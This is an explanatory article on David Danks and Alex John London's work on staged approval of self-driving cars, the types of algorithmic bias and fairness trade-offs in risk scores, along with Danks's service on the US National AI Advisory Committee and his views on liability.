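# David Danks and Alex John London on algorithmic bias, self-driving cars and black-box medical AI

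## Who Danks and London are, and the debate they joined in 2016

David Danks and Alex John London are philosophers who write about how to judge and regulate machines that make decisions. They worked together at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and published joint papers in 2017 and 2018. In those papers they proposed that regulators approve self-driving cars in stages, as they approve drugs, and argued that the phrase "algorithmic bias" covers many different things, some of them harmless or useful. In 2019 London, writing alone, argued that doctors can reasonably rely on medical AI that gives no explanation for its outputs, provided it has proved accurate in tests.

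Danks came to AI from the study of the mind. He took his first degree in philosophy at Princeton and his doctorate at UC San Diego, then spent 18 years at Carnegie Mellon, according to Marzette, in *UC San Diego's David Danks Appointed to National AI Advisory Committee*. At Carnegie Mellon he held a chair in philosophy and psychology, headed the philosophy department and served as chief ethicist of the Block Center for Technology & Society, according to *Dr. David Danks*, a biography from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Much of his research concerns causal learning, which is how a person, an animal or a machine works out from observation what causes what. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain, and someone who has only watched barometers needs a way to tell that the falling needle is a sign of the storm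 and not its cause. Danks writes algorithms that try to find causes in data, and he models how people find them.

London works on research ethics. A clinical trial exposes some people to a treatment of unknown value so that doctors can learn whether to give it to others. Research ethicists study when that is acceptable, how much evidence should come before a larger trial, and when to stop. London directed Carnegie Mellon's Center for Ethics and Policy and later became the university's K&L Gates Professor of Ethics and Computational Technologies. His book *For the Common Good* treats medical research as a cooperative undertaking that owes the public the information its health system needs. His joint papers with Danks draw on this field when they compare cars to drugs.

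### Learning algorithms, black boxes and autonomous systems

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the steps. With a learning algorithm, the programmer instead writes a procedure that derives a rule from examples.

Suppose a hospital wants software that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. Engineers collect many thousands of old X-rays, each with a doctor's diagnosis attached, to use as training data. The software starts with a formula that contains a great many adjustable numbers, initially random. It computes a score for an X-ray, compares the score with the doctor's diagnosis, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes through the collection, the errors stop shrinking. The engineers then stop adjusting the numbers, and the hospital can run the finished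 formula, called a model, on new patients. Nobody has written a rule for recognizing pneumonia. If the doctors regularly made the same mistake, or if nearly all the X-rays came from one kind of patient, the model will probably reproduce the mistake or do worse on other patients.

A model of this sort is often a black box. The hospital can check its outputs against the patients' later diagnoses, but nobody can read through its millions of numbers and work out why a particular X-ray got a high score. People also use "black box" for software whose owner keeps its workings secret. The owner's engineers may understand that software perfectly well, so a court could order them to explain it, but an order would not help with a model whose own engineers cannot trace how it reached a score.

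An autonomous system is a machine that works out what situation it is in and chooses what to do, without a person making each choice. A self-driving car has to recognize a cyclist ahead, estimate where the cyclist is going, and brake or steer. Simple cruise control only holds a speed, and the driver does the rest. How autonomous a piece of software is depends partly on the job people give it. The X-ray model is not autonomous while a radiologist reads its score and decides on treatment, but it would become part of an autonomous system if the hospital let it send patients home.

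### The debate in 2016

Self-driving cars and scoring software were both in the news in 2016. In May, Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score that courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. The reporters compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what those people did over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, about 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high risk score, against about 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Much of the argument that followed was about which of these measurements shows bias. In September, Uber began carrying passengers around Pittsburgh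 in self-driving Fords, with an engineer at the wheel to take over. It had hired about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics center the year before. Within a week, the US Department of Transportation issued the first federal policy on automated vehicles. The department asked manufacturers to explain how they had dealt with 15 matters, including crashworthiness, cybersecurity and ethical considerations, but compliance was voluntary. It also raised the possibility of requiring government approval before sale, which would be a large change because US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards.

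### Danks on the National AI Advisory Committee

In July 2021 Danks left Carnegie Mellon for UC San Diego, where he held a joint appointment in data science and philosophy. In April 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce appointed him one of the 27 inaugural members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president on AI. The other members came from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, the labor federation AFL-CIO, universities and nonprofits.

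Congress called for the committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, provides the staff, and one of its employees must approve every agenda. Under NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), the committee functions "solely as an advisory body". It can hear experts, publish findings and send recommendations to the president, and it must report to the president and Congress at least once every three years. It cannot write regulations or approve or ban products. Working groups may not advise the government directly, because the full committee must first agree on any recommendation. Members are unpaid, and those who mention the committee when speaking for themselves must add that the views are their own.

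These rules make it hard to trace any one member's influence, and Danks's is no exception. The clearest record of his part concerns the first-year report, which NAIAC (2023) addressed to President Biden. It contains 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions under four themes: trustworthy AI, research and development, the workforce, and international cooperation. Danks belonged to two of the five working groups that developed it, on trustworthy AI and on international cooperation. Under the corresponding themes the committee asked the government to

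- promote NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling risks throughout a system's life, at home and abroad;
- fill vacant AI posts in the White House and put someone in charge of AI at each agency;
- give civil rights enforcement enough money to deal with AI; and
- set up a multilateral research institute with allied countries.

The committee had some reason to press for basic administration, since research it cited by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho found that 13 of 23 large agencies known to use AI had not published the inventory of uses that a 2020 executive order required. Ten members added signed statements to the report. Four of them, Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, complained that the committee had not committed itself firmly enough to civil and human rights. Danks did not add a statement, so the report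 does not show where he stood on that disagreement.

He was not among the nine NAIAC members who wrote *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI* (July 2023), and a disclaimer on its first page states that it does not represent the views of the full committee. It is still one of NAIAC's more useful publications. It covers nine concerns that people raise about AI, from inaccuracy to human extinction, and ten tools a government might use, including licensing, audits, taxes and approval before sale. The group argued that a tool has to fit the harm. A tax on energy-hungry computing, for instance, might reduce pollution but could make it more expensive for outsiders to test whether a model is accurate. The group also pointed out that regulators can only enforce what they can measure, and that there are few agreed measures of qualities such as fairness. Risk can also vary within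 an industry, since an employer might let a language model reject applicants while a job seeker might use the same model to find vacancies.

NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* on AI safety came out in May 2024, after two panels of outside experts that included Angwin, by then at another newsroom. The committee concluded that safety depends heavily on where and how people use a system, and that testing a model by itself is not enough. It cited a survey in which 86% of evaluations of generative AI covered only what the system could do, not how people interact with it or how it affects society. The remedies it mentioned included pilots, staged release plans, and impact studies before and after release. It recommended that the new US AI Safety Institute, a NIST body for testing AI, take a broad view of safety, and that the government fund more empirical research.

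The passage resembles earlier work by Danks and London, who had tied the safety of self-driving cars to the circumstances of use and proposed widening permission in steps. Danks should not be credited with it, however, because he is not among the document's six named contributors, and the committee drew these points from its expert witnesses and published research. A quorum of members approved the text, which does not record how each member voted.

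NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) gives a generous account of the committee's influence. It matches the committee's recommendations with parts of the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023, including chief AI officers in federal agencies, a White House AI council, and a pilot of a national research resource to give academics computing power and data. The overlap is real, but it does not show that the committee caused any of this. The research resource already had its own task force. The committee also marked its recommendation for an AI safety institute as implemented, although it made that recommendation in December 2023, a month after NIST launched the institute. The committee can more safely claim a large public record. By May 2024, it had heard more than 70 experts in 26 public sessions and issued 18 recommendation papers and memos (NAIAC 2024).

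President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Eight days later the committee voted for a draft report to the new administration, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). In it, NAIAC (2025) set out ten priorities:

1. the workforce;
2. public awareness and literacy;
3. education;
4. science;
5. health;
6. government;
7. small businesses, entrepreneurs and nonprofits;
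8. AI governance;
9. AI for the American people, meaning useful projects that companies have too little reason to pursue; and
10. law enforcement.

The members deliberately linked their advice to orders from Trump's first term. They still asked for more money for the AI Safety Institute, whose budget they put at about $10 million, and for a shared federal framework for testing AI models, so that each agency would not have to invent its own. The trade news outlet Nextgov/FCW, in *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025), reported a further vote on the final version, which was to go through NIST and the Secretary of Commerce to the White House.

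Danks's three-year term began on April 15, 2022, and ended in April 2025 unless the Secretary of Commerce renewed it. Later biographies suggest he served only one term. In 2026, the Tom Tom Festival introduced him as someone who "was an inaugural member". NIST no longer posts the list of members and provides it only on request.

The committee seems to be largely dormant. Its official web page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, listed no scheduled meetings when NIST last updated it on July 22, 2026, though the charter calls for at least two a year. NIST was still accepting nominations. The committee still legally exists, since its charter runs until September 2028 unless the government ends or renews it earlier.

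### The move to Virginia

Danks moved from San Diego to the University of Virginia in January 2026 and is now the Polk Jefferson Scholars Foundation Distinguished University Professor of Philosophy, Artificial Intelligence, and Data Science. The Jefferson Scholars Foundation's *Foundation-funded professorship brings leading AI ethics and philosophy scholar to UVA* (2025) puts the endowment at $10 million and describes a joint appointment in the College of Arts & Sciences and the School of Data Science. He brought his research lab with him and began by teaching a course on data ethics.

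Danks still uses self-driving cars as an example. In an interview for The Cavalier Daily's *David Danks — professor of AI ethics and philosophy — arrives at the University*, he discussed the speed limit. A car that always obeys the limit may endanger human drivers around it who do not. An engineer could make the car safer by letting it speed, but would then have to tell the legal department that the company had designed a car to break the law. Danks thinks the company cannot have both safety and obedience to the law, and that it needs people trained in ethics, as well as lawyers, to help it choose. He said engineers at firms such as Waymo understand that the problem exists but regard it as somebody else's job.

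## 2017 and 2018: approving self-driving cars in stages, as drugs are approved

In January 2017 Danks and London published "Regulating Autonomous Systems: Beyond Standards" in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. They argued for drug-style approval, starting from the claim that the tests regulators apply to ordinary cars cannot show whether a self-driving car is safe. Rea (2017) summarized the essay for Carnegie Mellon in *Model Driverless Car Regulations After Drug Approval Process, AI Ethics Experts Argue*. London and Danks (2018) restated the argument in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* and turned it into a detailed proposal.

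### Why a performance standard needs a known context

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles and the states license drivers, according to the research organization RAND. Many of the federal rules are performance standards, which are pass-or-fail tests of a particular function under specified conditions. A braking test, for example, sets a maximum stopping distance for a given speed and road surface. The result is useful as long as somebody keeps the car within suitable conditions. Normally the driver does this, for instance by switching off cruise control when traffic thickens.

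A self-driving car has to make that judgment itself. It must recognize from a few orange cones that it is entering a construction zone, for instance, and then pick a suitable speed. Danks and London reasoned as follows:

1. A performance standard specifies what a machine must do in a known context of operation, meaning circumstances such as roads, weather and traffic.
2. In an ordinary car, the driver or the other parts of the car settle what the context is.
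3. A self-driving car has to identify the context, and it drives on roads where nobody can list every context in advance.
4. Regulators therefore cannot fill in the "specified conditions", and the standard lacks its precondition.

London and Danks concluded of performance standards for self-driving cars that it was "not even clear that such standards are possible". In 2018 they listed seven things a regulator would need to know first, including whether the set of driving contexts is finite, whether a car can recognize each context by its features, whether those features are the same everywhere, and how quickly a car recovers after a mistake. They objected that performance standards presuppose answers to these questions, though they did not think the questions unanswerable.

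Danks and London also did not think an ordinary driving test would be enough. An examiner watches a learner perform a few tasks and assumes that someone who can do those can cope with the rest of driving. That assumption is reasonable for a person, who has had years of practice at recognizing people, vehicles and bad weather, but it may not be for software.

Danks and London mainly criticized the US Department of Transportation's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (September 2016), which proposed new metrics, thresholds and test procedures for self-driving cars. They were a little hard on it, since the department was considering more than performance standards. The policy also has a chapter on new regulatory tools and an appendix on the aviation regulator's tools.

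### What the regulator would approve

London and Danks wanted regulators to approve an "ensemble", which consists of a vehicle's hardware, its software, and the assumptions about where and how it will operate. They gave the example of a delivery truck that carries packages from an airport to a few depots along controlled roads. Its developers know the routes and roughly what traffic and obstacles to expect. If the company then used the same truck and software to deliver to any address in a city, it would need new approval. London and Danks count this as a second ensemble because the truck would have to recognize many more situations.

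A company can also make an ensemble safer by shrinking it. Even the airport truck will sometimes come to a closed road, so its developers must either make it able to find another route or not run it when there are detours.

London and Danks say a regulator should reassess an ensemble whenever any part of it changes. This is awkward for software because companies change their products constantly, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same after approval. A workable law would have to specify how small an update must be for a company to skip the tests, which London and Danks do not do.

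### Three stages of testing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company try a new drug on people only after laboratory and animal studies. Trials usually start small and grow. If the results are good enough, the FDA approves the drug for a particular condition and keeps watching for side effects. London and Danks think this caution is justified because doctors often do not know exactly why a drug works or which patients will react badly. They argue that engineers are in a similar position with self-driving cars.

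The 2017 version began with "pre-clinical" simulations, followed by driving on real roads with trained human "co-pilots", and then monitored permits that would loosen as the cars met their goals. In 2018, Danks and London described three stages.

Early-phase testing takes place in simulators and on closed tracks. Engineers vary the conditions to find out where the car fails, and they may discover contexts they had not thought of. They also build a model that predicts which changes in the surroundings will cause trouble. Before the car goes on a public road, the company gives the regulator the hardware and software details and the assumptions behind its predictions.

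In transitional testing, the company puts the car on real roads under close watch, starting in easy conditions and adding harder ones. Engineers check whether the car handles the contexts they predicted and look for any they missed. This stage ends when both the company and the regulator think the car can operate independently in its intended area.

Confirmatory testing measures how reliable the ensemble is over a longer period in ordinary conditions. Trained engineers supervise at first and log every intervention. If they change the car to fix a fault, it may have to repeat earlier tests. London and Danks compare this stage to the period after a drug's approval, when doctors prescribe it to a wider range of patients and the manufacturer reports what happens.

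### Why two million crash-free miles may show little

Companies often advertise how far their cars have driven without an accident. London and Danks call a claim of two million accident-free miles "relatively uninformative" because it leaves out where and in what conditions the car drove.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1% of the two million miles, or 20,000 miles, were driven in rain at night, and the car crashes on average once per 50,000 such miles. The expected number of crashes is 20,000 / 50,000 = 0.4. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is *e*<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 67%, even though the car is dangerous in these conditions.

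To rule out a crash rate that high with 95% confidence, the company would need about 150,000 crash-free miles in night rain. If night rain makes up 1% of ordinary driving, collecting those miles would take 15 million miles in total. If the company deliberately sent its cars out on rainy nights, it would need only the 150,000. This is why London and Danks want engineers to design the tests instead of just recording what happens in ordinary driving.

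More miles provide better evidence, and Waymo, which runs the largest paid robotaxi service in the United States, has now driven far more than two million. Its researchers have reported that its cars have much lower rates of injury crashes than human drivers, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that studies comparing automated and human driving vary in scope and results. A good average can also hide a specific weakness. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Waymo recently recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

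### The regulator's powers

London and Danks proposed an agency like the FDA with the power to

- keep a vehicle off the market until its developer shows that it is safe and reliable enough;
- compel the developer to hand over all data from design, development and testing, while keeping trade secrets confidential;
- monitor the vehicle after approval; and
- order changes to vehicles it has already approved.

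The second power is the most unusual. A regulator testing brakes only needs to know that the car stopped in time, but London and Danks say the new agency must also learn, roughly, "why an AV [autonomous vehicle] performs as it does". They mostly mean the conditions in which engineers tested the car and the assumptions behind their predictions, not a full explanation of each maneuver.

Investigators had already faced this problem after Joshua Brown died in Florida in May 2016, when his Tesla, running on its Autopilot software, hit a truck crossing the road. Jack Stilgoe describes the case in *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Tesla gave investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) a great deal of data. They could tell from it that the car had not detected the truck, but they could not tell why.

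The agency would also set benchmarks for each context, such as a tolerable accident rate. So London and Danks still rely on standards, but they expect regulators to develop them from evidence during testing and to approve each vehicle only for the contexts in which it met them.

The lawyer Andrew Tutt made a separate, broader proposal in "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017). He wanted a federal agency to sort many kinds of algorithms by risk and require some to be approved before sale.

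### Objections

London and Danks admit that their system would slow some development. But they argue that people cannot judge the safety of a car's software the way they judge a phone, and that a bad choice can kill. They also think approval would help good companies, since a cheap, dangerous car could turn the public against all self-driving cars.

The Niskanen Center (2016), a Washington think tank, had already argued more forcefully against requiring approval before sale, saying it would raise costs, discourage new companies and delay a technology that could save tens of thousands of lives. London and Danks answer that the benefits of approval "likely" outweigh the delay, but they give no estimate, and they concede that the data to judge the cars' promised benefits did not yet exist. If self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, a long delay could lead to more deaths than it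 prevents. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues instead that approval criteria would encourage innovation in these cars.

Stilgoe doubts that a better average safety record would be enough. Airline passengers would not accept frequent crashes just because flying was still safer than driving, and they expect investigators to find the cause of each one. He also worries that each company keeps what it learns to itself. The agency London and Danks propose could partly remedy this by passing safety lessons between competitors.

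The second objection is that, unlike patients in a drug trial, pedestrians near a test car have not agreed to take part. London and Danks accept that this concern is legitimate, but reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable and that an agency able to stop the experiment is better than none. Such an agency would make the experiment safer, but pedestrians still would not have agreed to it.

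London and Danks mention only briefly the risk of capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Stamp, in *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems*, argues that rules made in advance reduce this risk, because they settle each party's duties before an accident gives companies reason to press regulators for leniency. London and Danks expect their proposal to face political difficulty, because its costs would fall on a few developers with good reason to resist, while its benefits would be spread thinly over the public. They offer it for debate and do not claim that Congress would pass it.

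### The Uber crash and California's permits

On March 18, 2018, six weeks after London and Danks's paper appeared at a conference, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labeled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

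This is close to the failure that London and Danks had feared, since the car misread its situation and recovered too slowly. Early-phase testing might well have exposed the problem if someone had thought to walk across the track away from a crosswalk. But Uber already had a human "co-pilot" in the car, one of the safeguards in the 2017 essay, and the co-pilot did not prevent Herzberg's death.

California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a special permit. In December 2016, Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which did not require one.

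California comes closer to staged approval. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. It began issuing the first kind in 2014, before Danks and London wrote their essay, and added the others in 2018. Companies must specify the conditions in which their cars will drive, and report crashes. In October 2023 the department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian in San Francisco. Officials accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information and said it had not at first shown them footage of the dragging. But the department still relies heavily on each company's own tests and its certification that the car is safe, whereas London and Danks wanted the regulator to see all the data.

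### Federal rules and the search for a driving test

The federal government still has no general system for approving self-driving cars before sale. Carmakers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, regards this as an advantage over countries that require approval first, according to Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*. NHTSA does have two of the powers on London and Danks's list. It collects crash reports and can force a recall when it finds a safety defect.

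A company does need an exemption to sell a car without equipment that the standards require, such as mirrors. Oddly, this means federal officials may have to approve the missing mirrors but not how the car drives. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported on the current dispute in *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026). In September 2026 NHTSA began investigating why Tesla had certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors, without seeking an exemption. Tesla had until October 30 to answer, and there was no public news by December 3. Tesla has meanwhile extended the service from Austin to Dallas. NHTSA is finishing a rule for cars without manual controls, which may make such exemptions unnecessary.

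The agency is also trying to write the kind of test that Danks and London thought might be impossible. In the federal rulemaking agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA says it plans "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests of a car's driving skills and concedes that no uniform approach exists. The agenda scheduled a first request for public comment for October 2026. Morrison wants to finish before President Trump's term ends. IT之家 reported that the agency has begun pilot tests at intersections on a closed site, using movable dummies of vehicles and pedestrians. The tests are part of ASCEND, a project the agency runs with an industry consortium.

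Limiting the context is part of the solution. Engineers call the conditions for which they build a system its "operational design domain", a term that NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) also uses. If a company excludes snow, for example, regulators can concentrate on the remaining conditions. The AVSC, an industry consortium, recommends testing a broad set of skills in important scenarios within that domain. It has also pointed out, in a statement carried by AI Online, that human driving tests do not cover every situation either.

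That reply is reasonable, but it solves only part of the problem. The car still has to notice that it has started to snow, and Waymo's trouble with construction zones shows that a car can drive well in general and fail in a situation that most people recognize at once. Regulators can clearly write a test for a particular intersection, but it is still uncertain whether a set of such tests can predict how a car will behave in situations nobody has listed. Danks and London were probably too pessimistic if they meant that no useful standard could exist. They were right about the difficulty, since almost ten years later the United States has no such standard in force.

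Simulation has moved faster. In November 2026 the International Organization for Standardization published its first standard for showing that virtual tests of automated vehicles are trustworthy, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. The standard could make early-phase testing more credible, but it does not require anyone to do that testing.

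In its national strategy of September 3, 2026, the Department of Transportation promises the first federal standards for automated driving skill, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the strategy creates no binding obligations. Holland & Knight (2026) reported in July that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems, national data sharing and a voluntary pilot program that could override state laws. Depending on how Congress wrote it, the pilot program could weaken California's permits without replacing them with an equivalent federal system.

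### Britain's approval law

Britain used to allow tests on any public road without official permission, according to *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018). The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed a long review by the Law Commissions, requires government authorization before a company can put a self-driving car into general use. As Stamp explains, the company must supply information and meet safety standards, and the law settles in advance who is responsible while the car drives itself. The government can also investigate authorized cars and suspend or withdraw their authorization.

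The Act contains most of the powers London and Danks wanted, but not their three testing stages. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to judge how well it works. Stamp cites the 2017 essay in a footnote on what autonomous systems are, but there is no evidence that the essay influenced the Act.

### Danks on liability in 2026

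Even a good approval system will let some dangerous cars through, and someone has to be held responsible for the harm. In the University of Virginia's *Q&A* in April 2026, Danks said he fears that companies will keep naming a human who is accountable but has no real control, such as a radiologist who must sign off on AI diagnoses without time to check them. Such people would become "perpetual scapegoats". The Uber case fits his description fairly well, although the safety driver was supposed to watch the road. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable and charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

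Danks would rather start with product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. Companies could then negotiate by contract who pays. He thinks this will not be enough, because AI systems increasingly do surprising things that no one directly asked for. If a privately owned self-driving car crashes while its owner is elsewhere, the owner, the manufacturer or a separate self-driving insurance policy might have to pay. He expects that society will have to decide which within five to ten years.

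He also suggested that AI systems might need some form of legal personhood, as corporations have. A system could then hold insurance, or own property that a court could seize to compensate a victim. He did not work out the details, which would determine whether victims benefit. If the system had little money and no insurance, and the victim could no longer sue the manufacturer, the victim would be worse off than under ordinary product liability.

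## August 2017: what it means to call an algorithm biased

Seven months after their essay on self-driving cars, Danks and London published *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017), a paper for an international AI conference. People were applying the phrase "algorithmic bias" to Google searches, Facebook feeds, photo apps and court risk scores, and Danks and London thought these complaints had too little in common to share a single remedy. The paper gives a neutral definition of bias and sorts biases by where they enter a system. It also argues that engineers should leave some biases in place and even add some deliberately.

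### Bias as deviation from a standard

Danks and London define bias as deviation from a standard. An estimate is statistically biased if it departs from, say, the true figure for a population, and a judgment is morally biased if it departs from a moral norm. The standard can also be legal, social or psychological. The same system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another, so calling it biased is not very informative unless the speaker names the standard.

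Danks and London give the example of two professions. In the US labor statistics they used, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech-language pathologists. Both professions have a statistical bias relative to the population, which is about half women. Whether either has a moral bias depends on what the share ought to be and how the gap arose, which the percentages don't show. In a footnote, Danks and London say the engineering figure is more suspicious because women have historically faced workplace discrimination and men have not, but they do not rule out unfair obstacles for men in speech pathology.

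### Five sources of bias

The most familiar source of algorithmic bias is training data. Suppose a company plans to sell a self-driving car throughout the United States but trains it only in Pittsburgh. The car may learn local customs, such as letting an oncoming driver turn left first when the light goes green. Its data are a biased sample of American driving, though not of Pittsburgh driving. Skewed data can also be useful. If an algorithm helps allocate healthcare, and the current allocation is unjust, engineers might train it on data that reflect a fairer distribution so that it does not preserve the injustice.

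Algorithmic focus bias concerns which information a system uses. For example, the law may forbid a lender from considering an applicant's race, even if race helps to predict who will repay. An algorithm that uses race then violates the legal standard, while one that ignores it meets that part of the standard but loses some accuracy, which Danks and London count as a statistical bias.

Algorithmic processing bias comes from the calculation itself, and engineers often choose it. An unbiased estimator is a formula that gives the right answer on average, but with little data it can be far off in any one case. Suppose a hospital's true complication rate is 20% and an analyst has records for ten patients. The raw percentage is right on average, but its typical error is about 12.6 percentage points. The midpoint between the raw percentage and a national average of 15% is 2.5 points too low on average,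 but its typical error is only about 6.8 points, because a few unlucky patients move it half as far. Statisticians call this the bias-variance tradeoff. Danks and London also count an "ethical governor", such as software that stops an autonomous weapon from firing near a protected historical site, as a processing bias.

Transfer context bias arises when someone uses a system outside the context its developers built it for. A research hospital's system will probably make statistical errors in a rural clinic, where the patients are different. If its developers also assumed that the clinic would have the research hospital's staff and equipment, the system may recommend a morally bad use of scarce resources. Whether a failure counts as transfer context bias or training data bias depends on what the developers intended. An American self-driving car that fails on British roads has a transfer problem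 if its maker intended it only for the United States, and a training data problem if its maker intended it for the whole world. This is a weakness in the scheme, because a company could shift blame to its customers by writing a narrower statement of intended use.

Interpretation bias arises when the user, or another part of the system, misinterprets an algorithm's output. Danks and London give the example of regression, which predicts one quantity from others by giving each of them a weight, called a coefficient. A regression that predicts how much people smoke from how much they cough will give coughing a sizable coefficient. Someone who mistakes this coefficient for a measure of cause and effect might try to reduce smoking with cough syrup.

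### Deciding what to do about a bias

Danks and London recommend two steps, the first of which is to decide whether a bias is a problem all things considered. For instance, some philosophers think a self-driving car should minimize deaths, whoever is at risk, while others think it may favor its passengers. By the first group's standard, a car that favors its passengers is biased. But Danks and London think it reasonable to expect that self-driving cars will reduce road deaths. They argue that there might be an obligation to keep the bias if favoring passengers turned out to be the only way to get people to trust the cars.

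If the bias is a problem, the second step is to correct it. Engineers can change the data or the algorithm, or restrict where people use the system. Users can also rely less on the output, for example by refusing to act on a risk score alone. If none of this works, someone has to choose the least bad option.

An invented example shows how one bias can offset another. Health officials want to know how common a disease is in a region where half the people live in cities and half in the countryside. The disease affects 10% of urban people and 30% of rural people, so the true rate is (0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 30%) = 20%. But the officials' sample is 80% urban and 20% rural, so their raw estimate is (0.8 × 10%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 14%.

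They can correct this by reweighting, which distorts the sample to match the population. Each urban person counts as 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 of a person, and each rural person as 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 people. In a sample of 100, the 8 urban cases then count as 5 and the 6 rural cases as 15, which restores the true rate of 20%.

This works only if the officials know the true urban and rural shares and the 20 rural people in the sample are typical. One extra rural case would also move the estimate by 2.5 points instead of 1. Danks contributed to *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2018 primer from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The primer warns that developers rarely know the full extent of such a mismatch, so they usually cannot correct for it completely.

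### Gender as a proxy

Danks and London leave open whether an algorithm may use gender as a proxy for a trait that nobody objects to using. In this hard case, an employer wants to predict job performance, and a trait T helps to predict it but is hard to measure. Gender is easy to record and is correlated with T.

If T were the ability to lift 40 kilograms, an example from the UNIDIR primer, the employer could test each applicant and ignore gender. The difficulty arises when no such test exists. If 60% of women and 40% of men have T, an algorithm that gives women extra points will make better predictions on average, but it will also favor the 40% of women who lack T over the 40% of men who have it. Those men could reasonably complain that the employer judged them by their gender, and the employer could reply that it only cared about T.

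Deleting gender from the data does not reliably solve the problem. Fazelpour and Danks (2021) point out in *Algorithmic bias*, a survey for philosophers, that other variables often carry the same information, as zip codes do for race in the United States. An algorithm can therefore reproduce a racial pattern even if it has never received anyone's race.

### Court risk scores and incompatible measures of fairness

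Danks and London used court risk scores as a prominent example of several biases being called by one name. The UNIDIR primer later traced the problem to two of the five sources of bias. The training data included people's past contacts with the police and whether police arrested them again, so groups that the police watched more closely looked more dangerous. Courts also misread the score as the chance that someone would commit another crime, when it was the chance of another arrest.

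ProPublica and Northpointe, which sold the COMPAS score, had disagreed about which statistics show bias. Papers by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in 2016 and by Alexandra Chouldechova in 2017 explained why both could be partly right. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot have both the same predictive value and the same error rates in each group. The invented score below shows why.

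| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Score labels high risk | 50 | 20 |
| High risk and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| High risk but do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders labeled high risk | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders labeled high risk | 40% | 10% |

A high-risk label means the same thing in both groups, and the score catches the same share of reoffenders. Yet a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get the label in group A. The general relationship is

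false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *t*

where *p* is the group's reoffending rate, *v* is the share of high-risk people who reoffend, and *t* is the share of reoffenders whom the score catches. If *v* and *t* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the score makes no false alarms or catches nobody. A court could equalize them only by giving up one of the other equalities.

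Danks and London did not cite these results, but they claimed that in some cases no system can be unbiased by every standard. The results prove this for an important group of statistical standards. As Fazelpour and Danks observe, the theorems can also apply to human decisions. The theorems do not show that a court must accept the reoffending rates in its data, which may partly reflect where the police make arrests.

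### Earlier and later accounts of bias

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds: "preexisting" bias, which comes from society or the designers; "technical" bias, which comes from the limits of the machine or the method; and "emergent" bias, which appears when people use the finished system. They were mainly interested in unfair discrimination, so most of what they classified was bad by definition. Danks and London's categories are similar but more detailed, and also include harmless and useful deviations.

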